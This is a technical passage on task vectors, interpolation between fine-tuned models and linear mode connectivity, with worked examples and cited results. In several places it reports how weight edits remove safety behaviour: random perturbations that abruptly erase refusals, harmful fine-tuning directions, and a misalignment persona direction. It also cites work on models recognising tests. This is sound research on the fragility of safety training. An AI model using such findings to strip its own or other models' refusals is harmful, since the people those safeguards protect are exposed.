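Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, develop this into an account of task arithmetic. They assume full-batch training, in which each step uses the whole dataset. Take two tasks, A and B, and one step of fine-tuning on each. Adding both vectors gives

θ_start + λ(τ_A + τ_B) = θ_start − λη [ ∇L_A(θ_start) + ∇L_B(θ_start) ].

The right-hand side is exactly one step of training on both tasks together, with a learning rate of λη. On this account, adding task vectors works because it imitates joint training.

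Adding task vectors is equivalent to joint training for the first gradient step, but only approximately so after that. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, with losses L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ − 3)² and learning rate η = 0.1. The initial gradients are −1 and −3, so the task vectors after one step are 0.1 and 0.3. Their sum is 0.4, and a joint step on L_A + L_B also moves the weight to 0.4. After a second step, the separate runs have reached 0.19 and 0.57, which add up to 0.76, but joint training has reached only 0.72. The sum overshoots because the separate runs compute their second gradients at 0.1 and 0.3, whereas joint training computes both at 0.4, where the losses are less steep.

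More generally, after two steps with λ = 1, the sum of the task vectors differs from the joint update by

−η² ( H_A ∇L_B + H_B ∇L_A ),

plus smaller terms. The gradients are those at the start, and H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each loss curves. In the example this is −0.01 × (−3 − 1) = 0.04, as expected. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap remains of order η² for any fixed number of steps, so it should be small when the learning rate is low and training is short.

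Their experiments on seven image datasets were consistent with this. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, though less clearly on some datasets, and the gradients of the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with that of the first epoch. Merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging them after full training. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that task vectors reach nearly their final direction early in training.

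The theorem describes real fine-tuning only approximately. An epoch in the theorem is a single step, whereas Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 images. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so even its first step does not point exactly along the gradient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover such optimisers, and their explicit error bounds apply only to simple feed-forward networks. The thesis *Model Merging* also says the gradient reading holds "under standard assumptions". It adds that task vectors inherit the low-rank structure of gradients, which means that a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the change.

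Even as an approximation, the account has consequences for what a vector can mean. The loss on a dataset is an average over its examples, so its gradient is an average too:

τ ≈ −(η/n) Σ ∇ℓ_i(θ_start),

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and n is the number of examples. For a language model, each ℓ_i is itself built up from the losses on individual tokens. The toxicity vector therefore adds together contributions from every token of every comment, abusive or not. Contributions that point the same way across many comments will dominate, and abuse is presumably one of them, but so is anything else that toxic comments share and the original model did not expect.

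Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a loss function, and this definition therefore matches the mathematics better than the names people give the vectors. A different loss on the same comments would generally have a different gradient, as would the same loss at a different starting point. Strictly, the vector represents the direction to move these weights to lower this loss on this dataset.

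The same reasoning makes the reversal test less impressive. Let q be any smooth measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of an insulting reply to some prompt. For small edits,

q(θ_start + λτ) ≈ q(θ_start) + λ τ·∇q(θ_start).

If adding a small multiple λ of a vector makes insults more likely, subtracting the same multiple must make them less likely, whatever the vector represents. A successful reversal at small λ therefore adds little to a successful sufficiency test. A reversal at larger λ is more informative because the approximation could have failed, but it shows only that the model's behaviour changes fairly smoothly along the line.

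If τ is roughly −η∇L, subtracting it is roughly a step of gradient ascent, yet gradient ascent destroyed the models that subtraction left intact. The two methods differ after the first step. Gradient ascent recomputes the gradient and can keep increasing the loss indefinitely, because this kind of loss has no upper limit. Subtraction moves along one fixed direction and stops at a λ chosen to protect other abilities. This would also explain why moving only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model worked so well.

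### Weight disentanglement

The approximation for q also shows where side effects come from. With τ = −η∇L, the change in q is −λη ∇L·∇q, so an edit leaves another behaviour unchanged only if the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, or if larger terms happen to cancel. Joint training has the same problem in principle, but it can correct side effects during training. Simple addition has no such correction, so it works only if the tasks are already separated in some way in the original model.

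Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this separation weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for input x, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. They assume that these sets do not overlap. The model is weight disentangled with respect to a group of task vectors if

f(x; θ_start + Σ λ_t τ_t) = g_0(x) + Σ g_t(x; λ_t τ_t),

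where each g_t is zero for inputs outside D_t, and g_0 is zero for inputs inside any of the sets. In other words, only the digit vector affects what the model does with digits, only the car vector affects what it does with cars, and on every other input the model behaves as it did before the edit.

To measure departures from this ideal, they compare a model edited with one vector to a model edited with two, and count how often the extra vector changes the prediction on inputs from the first vector's task. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

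ξ(λ_1, λ_2) = Σ E over x in D_t of dist( f(x; θ_start + λ_t τ_t), f(x; θ_start + λ_1 τ_1 + λ_2 τ_2) ),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, and dist is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. In CLIP the error was small near the original weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1.

This separation comes from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 from the same random starting weights. The copies averaged 48.5 per cent accuracy on their own tasks, but adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5 per cent, barely above the untrained network's 5.3 per cent. For the arithmetic to work, the shared starting weights must therefore already be trained.

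An earlier hypothesis was that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's output is almost a linear function of the change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing the model with its linear approximation,

f_lin(x; θ_start + τ) = f(x; θ_start) + τ·∇f(x; θ_start).

Adding the eight ordinary task vectors gave ViT-B/32 an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, but only 57.1 per cent when the model was replaced with its linear approximation. If the hypothesis were true, the two figures would be close. The real model's accuracy therefore depended partly on non-linear effects, which is another reason to treat the gradient account as a first approximation.

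But when they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, the resulting vectors suited it and task arithmetic improved. Addition reached 76.5 per cent. Subtraction lowered target accuracy to 10.9 per cent instead of 24.0 per cent, with the control score almost unchanged. The largest model also improved, from 85.1 to 88.5 per cent on addition and from 18.0 to 7.9 per cent on subtraction. This makes sense because each vector in a linear model adds its own term to the output, and other vectors cannot alter that term. The only interference left is the direct effect of one task's vector on the output for another task's inputs.

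Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, try to explain the separation and then to enforce it. They prove, under the linear approximation, that disentanglement follows if each task relies on its own set of internal features. Because real tasks often share features, which breaks the guarantee, they also propose a penalty to add to the loss during fine-tuning:

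Σ ‖ (ΔW)ᵀΔW − I ‖²,

where ΔW is the change to one weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the matrices being trained. The penalty is lowest when the columns of each ΔW are at right angles and have length 1. They argue that this also pushes the vectors for different tasks towards right angles.

With ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the merged model's accuracy from 70.3 to 73.4 per cent. As a share of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, this was a rise from 77.6 to 93.9 per cent. These figures imply that the separate models' accuracy fell from roughly 91 to 78 per cent. Much of the apparent reduction in interference must therefore come from the separate models getting worse, though the merged model did gain three points. The penalty also improved subtraction, lowering accuracy on the target task from 25.1 to 18.6 per cent.

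This work also complicates the use of cosine similarity as evidence of meaning. Several pairs of task vectors were noticeably similar without the penalty, but adding it largely removed the similarities, even though the datasets were the same and the merged model performed better on them. Cosine similarity therefore depends partly on the training method, and a low value does not show that two tasks have nothing in common.

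Disentanglement is useful for combining models, but it is close to the opposite of what a concept requires. By definition, a disentangled vector has no effect outside its own set of inputs. A toxicity vector that worked on forum comments but did nothing to film scripts could be perfectly disentangled and still fail the transfer test. The vector for handwritten digits doesn't meet the definition when it also improves accuracy on house numbers, yet that improvement is some of the better evidence that it captures something general.

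The definition also fits behaviours badly. Pictures of cars and pictures of digits form separate sets of inputs, but toxicity is a property of replies. Almost any prompt can receive an abusive or a polite reply, so there is no obvious set of inputs to which a toxicity vector's effect should be limited.

### The same vectors on different prompts

If a vector had one meaning everywhere, one might expect it to combine with another vector in much the same way whatever the prompt. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) tested how far this holds for language models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on separate datasets for maths, code, following instructions and safe responses. They rescaled the resulting vectors to equal size and added two at a time, θ_start + λτ_A + μτ_B, with λ and μ each ranging from 0 to 1.2. They call the results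 over this grid a composition surface.

To say whether two vectors interact, one needs a prediction of what would happen if they did not. Zhu and colleagues make it in terms of logits, the scores that a language model assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits with only one vector added, and ℓ_start those of the original model, the additive prediction is

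ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ_start.

The additive prediction uses the outputs observed along each axis, so each vector alone may have a complicated effect. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives the first a probability of 20 per cent. If adding either vector alone raises this to 40 per cent, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 8/3. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 16:9, so the additive prediction is 64 per cent. If the merged model gives any other probability, the difference counts as interaction.

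The interaction ratio compares this discrepancy with the total effect of the edit:

R = E[ JSD(p_merged, p_add) ] / E[ JSD(p_merged, p_start) ].

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The averages cover 60 prompts of one type and the 36 combinations in which both coefficients are above zero. The study's main comparison is between the code and safety pair of vectors and the code and maths pair.

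| Type of prompt | R, code + maths (%) | R, code + safety (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 | +6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 | +7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 | +2.0 |
| Maths | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |

On code prompts, the code vector interacts much more with the safety vector than with the maths vector. On maths prompts this difference vanishes, although the weights are the same. The contrast on code prompts also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and in a smaller Qwen model with all its weights fine-tuned. The result on maths prompts is less certain. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a difference of 2.0 points there, and measuring whole reference answers instead of only the first token gave a difference of 1.9 points on public maths questions.

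A random vector combined almost perfectly additively with the code vectors, with a ratio R between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Two code vectors from training runs that differed only in their random seed had an R of 9.3 per cent on code prompts, higher than code with safety. Part of this interaction may come from moving twice as far in one direction. Still, a lack of interaction is not evidence that two vectors both represent the same behaviour well, and vectors with more in common may well interact more.

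Interaction also depends on how a prompt is formatted. Zhu and colleagues ran 60 code prompts from public benchmarks in three formats. The difference between the two pairs was 6.9 points when the prompts were plain text, but 0.3 points when they were wrapped in the Alpaca template, a standard layout for instructions that the researchers had also used in fine-tuning. They predicted that Qwen's own chat template, which they had not used in fine-tuning, would also shrink the difference, but it increased to 12.5 points.

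A companion study of the same vectors, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the training template made the interaction between two vectors small only relative to the total change from the original model, which is the denominator of R. The template increased that total change about thirteenfold and left the absolute size of the interaction the same or larger. With six vectors added instead of two, R under the template was 0.82, so the template does not keep the ratio low in general.

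In the merged models that Zhu examined, performance collapsed because of the two vectors' separate effects, not because of interaction between them. Zhu replaced the collapsed models' internal states with those that would result if the two effects simply added up. The smaller model's score on code did not change, and a 7-billion-parameter model recovered at most 4 per cent of the performance it had lost.

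The thirteenfold increase matters more than the ratio for interpreting a vector. The same pair of vectors moved the model's output much further when a request for code used the fine-tuning template than when it was plain text. The vectors' effect therefore depends partly on that template, which has nothing to do with coding or safety. The gradient account predicts this, because the template was in every training example and so contributed to the vector.

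Variation across topics alone would be less troubling, because a safety vector could have a single meaning and still matter more for some prompts than for others. Safety may have little bearing on an arithmetic problem, for example. This does not explain variation across templates, since changing the template leaves the request the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that adding task vectors does not provide "a universal semantic coordinate system".

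Their evidence comes from only three training seeds and mostly concerns the first token of a reply. A test of whether the merged models wrote working code was too imprecise to confirm or exclude the contrast. They also did not check whether the model with the safety vector refused harmful requests, so "safety" here is the name of a dataset. Still, the results show that a claim such as "this vector increases safety" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts and the format. A test that uses only the training template may greatly overstate what the vector does elsewhere.

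## Interpolation as a test of a weight direction

Most of the edits described so far use a single value of λ, usually one that the researchers chose because it worked well. Interpolation uses many values. Researchers take two models with weights θ_0 and θ_1, compute the difference vector v = θ_1 − θ_0, and evaluate the models

θ(λ) = θ_0 + λv

for values of λ from 0 to 1. If a behaviour changes gradually along this line, it is tempting to conclude that v is an axis of a concept, with λ as its scale. The argument has four steps:

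1. The models at λ = 0 and λ = 1 differ in some behaviour, such as how often they refuse harmful requests.
2. The behaviour changes smoothly, and always in the same direction, as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. A line that had nothing to do with the concept would not produce such a change.
4. Therefore v represents the concept, and λ measures how much of it a model has.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, so the argument depends on step 3.

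Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. They interpolated between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that first reasons at length. Accuracy on maths problems and token count both rose with λ, and they concluded that λ is a "reliable proxy for reasoning depth". They also found that the model's internal state at the marker that opens its reasoning changed gradually with λ, and that the two models' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer.

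The cosine similarity is weaker support than it looks, because random noise of the same size would also pass the 0.99 mark. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, measured the distance between the same two models as 7.9 per cent of the length of the Instruct model's weights. A random vector of that length would be almost at right angles to the weights, so adding it would leave a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.079²) = 0.997.

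### What a sweep along one line cannot show

Comparing the Instruct and Thinking models at the two ends of the line doesn't show whether v represents a concept. Their developers trained them to behave differently, and v is by definition the difference between their weights. Some of what happens between the ends is also guaranteed, because a model's output probabilities are continuous functions of its weights. If the probability of refusing a request is 0.98 at one end and 0.02 at the other, it must take every intermediate value somewhere on the line. Interpolation is therefore informative only at points between and beyond the ends, and only about what continuity leaves open, such as whether the behaviour ever reverses and whether the model stays coherent.

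Even a smooth, coherent transition may be common. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, interpolated between models that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on different tasks. At each layer, the interpolated model's activations were often close to the same weighted average of the two original models' activations:

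a(x; θ(λ)) ≈ (1 − λ) a(x; θ_0) + λ a(x; θ_1).

This would explain, without reference to reasoning, the gradual change in internal states that Yang and colleagues observed. It also undermines step 3. Suppose one model was fine-tuned on contracts and another on recipes. Sentence length, formality and the use of numerals would all probably change gradually along the line between them, so the same vector would qualify as an axis for each of these properties.

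A second objection applies even if v does contain the concept. Suppose that v = c + n, where c changes the concept and n is a confound, which can enter through the training data or the loss. Every model on the line then has weights

θ(λ) = θ_0 + λc + λn,

so the concept and the confound always grow together. Let Q(a, b) be the behaviour score of a model with weights θ_0 + ac + bn. To find out what c does, one would have to vary a while holding b fixed, but the sweep measures only Q(λ, λ). If it produces some curve g(λ), then Q(a, b) = g(a), where only the concept matters, fits the results perfectly. So does Q(a, b) = g(b), where only the confound matters. Using more prompts or more finely spaced values of λ doesn't help, because every measurement still has a = b.

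For small edits, the slope of the curve is c·∇q + n·∇q, where ∇q is the gradient of the behaviour score at θ_0. The sweep measures only the sum of these two terms. A slope of 5 could be 5 + 0, 0 + 5 or 8 − 3, and in the last case the confound cancels part of the concept's effect.

Writing v = c + n also assumes that c exists. The equation holds for any vector c if n is set to v − c, so it does not establish that the concept has a direction in weight space, which is what the sweep was supposed to show.

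### Sharp and smooth curves

The way a model turns internal scores into outputs can make an interpolation curve change gradually or suddenly. The curve's shape alone is therefore not enough to show how the behaviour works, though people often take a gradual change as a sign of a continuous scale and a sudden one as a sign that a mechanism has switched on.

Suppose that the probability of refusing a particular request is σ(4 − 8λ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

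| λ | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | Refuse |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.12 | Comply |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | Comply |

The log-odds of refusal fall at a constant rate. The probability of refusal falls by 10 percentage points over the first quarter of the line and 38 over the second, which looks like a threshold. If the model always gives the more likely response, the refusal rate drops from 100 per cent to zero at λ = 0.5. So the same change in weights gives a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a step, depending on which measure the researcher plots.

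A smooth curve can be just as misleading. If ten requests each switch abruptly from refusal to compliance, the first at λ = 0.05, the second at 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, the average refusal rate falls by ten percentage points for every 0.1 increase in λ. The curve is roughly a straight line, although no request has an intermediate state.

The confound doesn't show up here either. Of the 8λ in the formula, 2λ might come from a change in the model's caution and 6λ from a new habit of starting every reply with "Sure", and the table would be the same.

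Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found that real edits fit the logistic picture over a limited range. For each question q, they wrote one answer that expresses a concept, A_p, and a matching answer that expresses its opposite, A_n. They then tracked

log [ P(A_p|q) / P(A_n|q) ]

while scaling three kinds of intervention: a direct edit to one layer's weights, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector. For small scaling factors, the log-odds changed roughly linearly. For larger ones, the curve bent and then levelled off. All three interventions produced curves of similar shape, so the shape is poor evidence about what any one of them represents.

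### Earlier work on lines from random weights

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used interpolation to study how hard neural networks are to train. They measured the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. The loss usually fell steadily, and they concluded that the tasks were relatively easy to optimise. Later experiments undermined this inference, which resembles step 3 in moving from a smooth curve to a fact about the underlying problem.

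Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied when the steady fall, known as monotonic linear interpolation, breaks down. Failures were more common with large learning rates, adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch of training examples. For small image classifiers trained with batch normalisation and stochastic gradient descent, none of 24 runs failed at a learning rate of 0.1, but 83 per cent of 24 failed at 1.0. The networks that did not show the steady fall had still trained without much difficulty, so the curve was a poor guide to how hard the task was.

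They also proved a condition under which the error must fall. If the network's output for an example reaches the correct answer at λ = 1, and its path from λ = 0 turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls the whole way. Any nearly straight path meets this limit on turning, whatever the network has learned.

Their most relevant experiment replaced the original starting weights with unrelated random ones. When the loss fell steadily along the line from the original starting weights to the trained weights, it also fell steadily along the lines from the random ones. Training had not used those random weights, so a steady fall in loss along a line does not show that the network learned something along that particular line.

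Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the curve's shape predicts how well the trained network performs on new images, and found that it does not do so reliably. They trained a standard image classifier with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a setting of 0.0001, the loss fell steadily along the line. With 0.0005, it stayed flat until close to the trained weights and then dropped suddenly, yet this setting gave the best test accuracy. The loss also fell steadily both when they pretrained on a larger set of images, which improved accuracy, and when they trained on less data, which reduced it.

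They also disputed a suggestion by Lucas and colleagues that the loss does not fall steadily when training moves the weights far. The loss fell steadily with fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not with 0.01, although the highest rate, 0.1, should move the weights furthest.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why some curves stay flat for so long. In a network with r layers and small starting weights, the part of the output that depends on the image passes through every layer, so at λ it is about λ^r times its final size. The biases in the last layer, which are constants added to each category's score, are λ times their final size. With ten layers and λ = 0.5, the image-dependent part is at about 0.1 per cent of its final size and the biases are at 50 per cent. The network therefore assigns every image to the category with the largest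 bias, and its accuracy is no better than chance. In the paper's experiments, networks trained without biases had a much shorter plateau in the error, or none. The sudden improvement at the end of the plateau in these networks comes from their depth and last-layer biases, so it is not evidence that a concept appears at that point.

These results do not transfer directly to difference vectors, because a line between two fine-tuned models starts from pretrained weights and is usually much shorter. If anything, this makes smooth curves less surprising. Vlaar and Frankle found that pretraining consistently removed the bumps in the loss for the type of network they studied.

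### Lines between instruction and reasoning models

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the same Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking models that Yang and colleagues used, and measured several behaviours at each point. The maths problems in the table come from AIME, an American competition. A reply counts as explicit reasoning if it contains the marker that closes a reasoning passage. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

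| λ | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths replies with explicit reasoning (%) | Tokens per maths reply | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6 | 0.0 | 15,097 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 16,794 | 79.7 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 1.4 | 12,448 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 11,189 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 99.9 | 17,574 | 86.9 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4 | 99.9 | 22,813 | 86.6 |

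Maths accuracy rises smoothly with λ, but explicit reasoning switches on between 0.4 and 0.6, replies are shortest in the middle, and instruction following gets worse before it recovers. A single quantity called "reasoning" that increases with λ can't account for all four columns in a simple way. A researcher who measured only maths accuracy would miss this and might call v a reasoning direction.

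In replies to the instruction-following test, the share with explicit reasoning rose from 1.6 to 69.9 to 99.6 per cent as λ went from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6. Wu and colleagues describe the middle of the line as a phase transition, and Lan and colleagues suggest that complex reasoning needs a critical threshold of weight changes. A simpler possibility, as in the logistic example, is that a steady internal shift produces the jump without any threshold in the weights. The corresponding log-odds are about −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5, which is close to a straight line, but three points averaged over many prompts are not enough to decide between these explanations.

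The location of the jump also depends at least partly on how hard the test questions are. Lan and colleagues sampled the line between a larger pair of Qwen3 models in steps of 0.01. Most of the improvement came between 0.60 and 0.63 on the 2024 AIME problems and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the harder 2025 set. On HMMT, which is harder still, significant improvement began only around 0.69.

Yang and colleagues also interpolated between a Qwen maths model and a DeepSeek reasoning model with the same architecture. At λ = 0.5, the merged model reasoned explicitly in 71 per cent of its replies to primary-school word problems, 13 per cent of its replies to a standard set of harder problems, and none of its replies to AIME problems. The weights were the same in all three cases, so reasoning depth depends on the prompt as well as on λ. Accuracy also does not always increase with λ. On the Qwen3-4B pair,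 the merged model at λ = 0.7 averaged 89.9 per cent across five maths tests, compared with 88.2 per cent for the Thinking model.

Linear interpolation may not be special either. Lan and colleagues tried three arbitrary ways of mixing the models, such as copying only the weights that differed most. The mixed models still worked and offered a similar trade-off between accuracy and length. Lan and colleagues suggest that interpolation approximates the checkpoints that would arise while training the Instruct model into the Thinking model. They acknowledge that the developers did not train the Thinking model that way and that the idea has no rigorous mathematical basis. If they are right, λ would measure progress through a training run, and would therefore reflect everything that the run changes.

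### A stronger design

Interpolation is more informative when researchers measure several behaviours at each λ. On a line from a cautious model to a compliant one, they might record refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, reply length and tone. If reply length stays constant while refusals of harmful requests fall, a change in length cannot explain the fall. Measuring several behaviours rules out only the confounds that researchers measure, but it can change how they interpret a result. For example, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that weight subspaces derived from safety training amplified both useful and harmful behaviour, which a test of only one of the two would have missed.

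A capability measure can show whether the behaviour changed because the model broke. Xu and colleagues use the combined probability of the two matched answers, P(A_p|q) + P(A_n|q). Suppose these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02 before an edit and 0.0006 and 0.0002 after it. The ratio is 3 both times, so the model's preference is unchanged, but the model is a hundred times less likely to give either sensible answer. In their experiments, the combined probability was generally highest near a scaling factor of zero and declined in both directions.

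Researchers also need to check that their behaviour score measures what they intended. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, interpolated from Meta's pretrained Llama-2-7B to its chat version and detected refusals by searching for keywords. With the chat model's prompt format, the pretrained model repeated the prompt's safety instructions, which contained the keywords, so the search wrongly counted some of its responses to harmful requests as refusals.

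A matched random control moves the weights the same distance in a random direction, which shows how much of the effect could come from the size of the change alone. Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models stayed safe near their original weights, but beyond a certain distance they abruptly lost almost all their refusals. Their general capability declined gradually, and they still wrote fluently when they complied with harmful requests. A sudden loss of refusals in an otherwise fluent model is therefore not enough to show that a direction is specific to safety.

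The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. *AsFT* (2025) reports that models stay safe when their weights are moved far along the direction of their alignment training, but quickly become unsafe when moved along a direction obtained from harmful fine-tuning. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) compares a targeted change with a random one of the same size and attributes any difference in their effects to direction rather than general fragility. It also runs every test on an ordinary model and a deliberately harmful one, which gives a floor and a ceiling for the results.

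Two experiments on activations illustrate both outcomes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) added a direction associated with broad misbehaviour to an untouched model's activations. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned replies rose to 45.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models recognise that they are being tested, the curve for a learned direction closely matched the curve for a random one. Without the random control, any trend in the learned direction's curve could have been mistaken for evidence about the concept.

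For the Qwen models, an experiment by Lan and colleagues comes close to a matched random control in weight space. They deleted a random half of the differences between the Instruct and Thinking models and doubled the rest to compensate. Each entry v_i of the difference vector v became either 0 or 2v_i, which is the same as adding +v_i or −v_i to it at random. This amounts to adding a random vector exactly as long as v, and it made the models almost completely lose the ability to produce language. The line between the two models is unusual because models along it keep working. This is good evidence that moving along v preserves capability, but it doesn't show which concept v represents, if any.

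Extrapolation tests values of λ below 0 and above 1, where no trained model determines the result in advance. If the behaviour keeps changing there, it is not merely a blend of the two known models. Song and Zheng describe a merging method whose performance continues to improve beyond the usual range. In the logistic example, however, moving from λ = 1 to 1.5 lowers the probability of refusal only from 0.02 to 0.0003, which a test with a hundred prompts would probably miss. Researchers should therefore plot log-odds or include requests that the end models refuse only some of the time.

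Researchers should also run the transfer test, which adds v to a third model that has the same ancestor but wasn't used to build v. Success rules out the possibility that v works only between the two models used to build it. The confound remains, though, because v could reduce refusals in the third model too by making it start replies with "Sure".

None of these additions fully separates c from n. That requires changing the proportions of the edit's components, for instance by scaling parts of v separately. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.8 in some of the model's 36 layers and left the others at the Instruct model's weights. When they changed only the last 24 layers, every maths reply contained explicit reasoning, but accuracy was 69.5 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent when they changed all 36. Changing only the first 12 layers more than doubled the length of replies, produced no explicit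 reasoning and lowered accuracy below the Instruct model's, to 42.5 per cent. Explicit reasoning and maths accuracy are therefore partly separable, although they rise together on the original line. *GRIP* (2026) learns a separate interpolation ratio for each module, which could help to map such differences if researchers also measured several behaviours.

A second vector also lets us test weights off the line. Suppose w = c + n′ comes from different data and has a different confound. Subtracting it from v = c + n cancels the concept and leaves v − w = n − n′. If refusals change along θ_0 + λ(v − w), at least one confound affects them. If refusals don't change, either neither confound affects them along this line or the two effects cancel. The test assumes that both vectors contain the same amount of c, and it cannot detect a confound they share, so the two datasets should have as little in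 common as possible apart from the concept.

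## Linear mode connectivity and shared mechanisms

Two trained models are linearly mode connected, or in the same basin, when the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them. Experiments do link connectivity to the mechanisms inside models, but mostly by showing that models which are not connected tend to work differently. This is much less useful for interpreting a difference vector than evidence that connected models work in the same way. If they did, connectivity could provide evidence about the mechanism behind a behaviour, which a smooth behavioural curve cannot.

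### Measuring a loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared copies of a network that differed only in the random noise of training, such as the order of the examples. They measured how far the highest error on the line between two copies lies above the mean error of the ends, and treated anything under 2 per cent as no barrier. For a loss L, the same measure is

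max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½ [ L(θ_0) + L(θ_1) ].

Others require only that the loss along the line between the two models never rise above the loss at its ends. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for two models with equal loss. If their losses differ, the workable version requires that the loss along the line never exceed the higher of the two.

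The two forms can give different results. Suppose the ends have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.33. The midpoint is then 0.01 above the mean of the ends, which is 0.32, but 0.01 below the higher end. Measuring from the mean shows that mixing the models raises the loss slightly compared with their average, while measuring from the higher end shows that the mixture is no worse than the worse model.

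Taken literally, the formula gives 0.02 for this line, because the maximum includes the end with a loss of 0.34. It would give 0.02 even if the loss changed in a perfectly straight line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, avoid the problem by applying the formula only to models with roughly equal losses. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, use a version that compares each point with the matching weighted average of the ends:

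B = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [ (1 − λ) L(θ_0) + λ L(θ_1) ] }.

At the midpoint, the weighted average equals the mean, so the barrier is again 0.01. From here on, "loss barrier" means B, and two models are linearly mode connected if B is close to zero.

### One loss for both models

The definition assumes that both models do well on the same loss. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, make this explicit by requiring comparable losses at both ends on one dataset. A harmful and a harmless model can't meet that requirement for the behaviour that separates them, because there is no behavioural loss that both minimise. Suppose one model complies with dangerous requests and the other refuses. On a set of compliant answers, the first might have a loss of 0.5 and the second 3.0. If the loss rises in a straight line between them, B is zero,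 even though most of the models on the line are still bad at producing those answers. On a set of refusals, the first model would have the higher loss.

The two models may well share a low loss on ordinary text, such as encyclopaedia articles. If they are linearly connected on that loss, models along the line between them keep their general ability, which helps to rule out that a behaviour changed because the model broke. This connectivity isn't evidence of how either model handles harmful requests.

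Researchers sometimes use the term "linear mode connectivity" more loosely. Yang and colleagues concluded that the Qwen Instruct and Thinking models are linearly mode connected because their weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99. But connectivity depends on the loss along the line between the models, which cosine similarity doesn't determine. Lan and colleagues randomly changed the signs of the differences between such models. This should have left the weights about as similar as before, but the resulting models could hardly produce language. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy along the line, which is better evidence that the models there work. However, this accuracy reflects ability at maths rather than a shared mechanism.

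### Barriers between identical networks

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute exactly the same thing. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write out the reason for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x),

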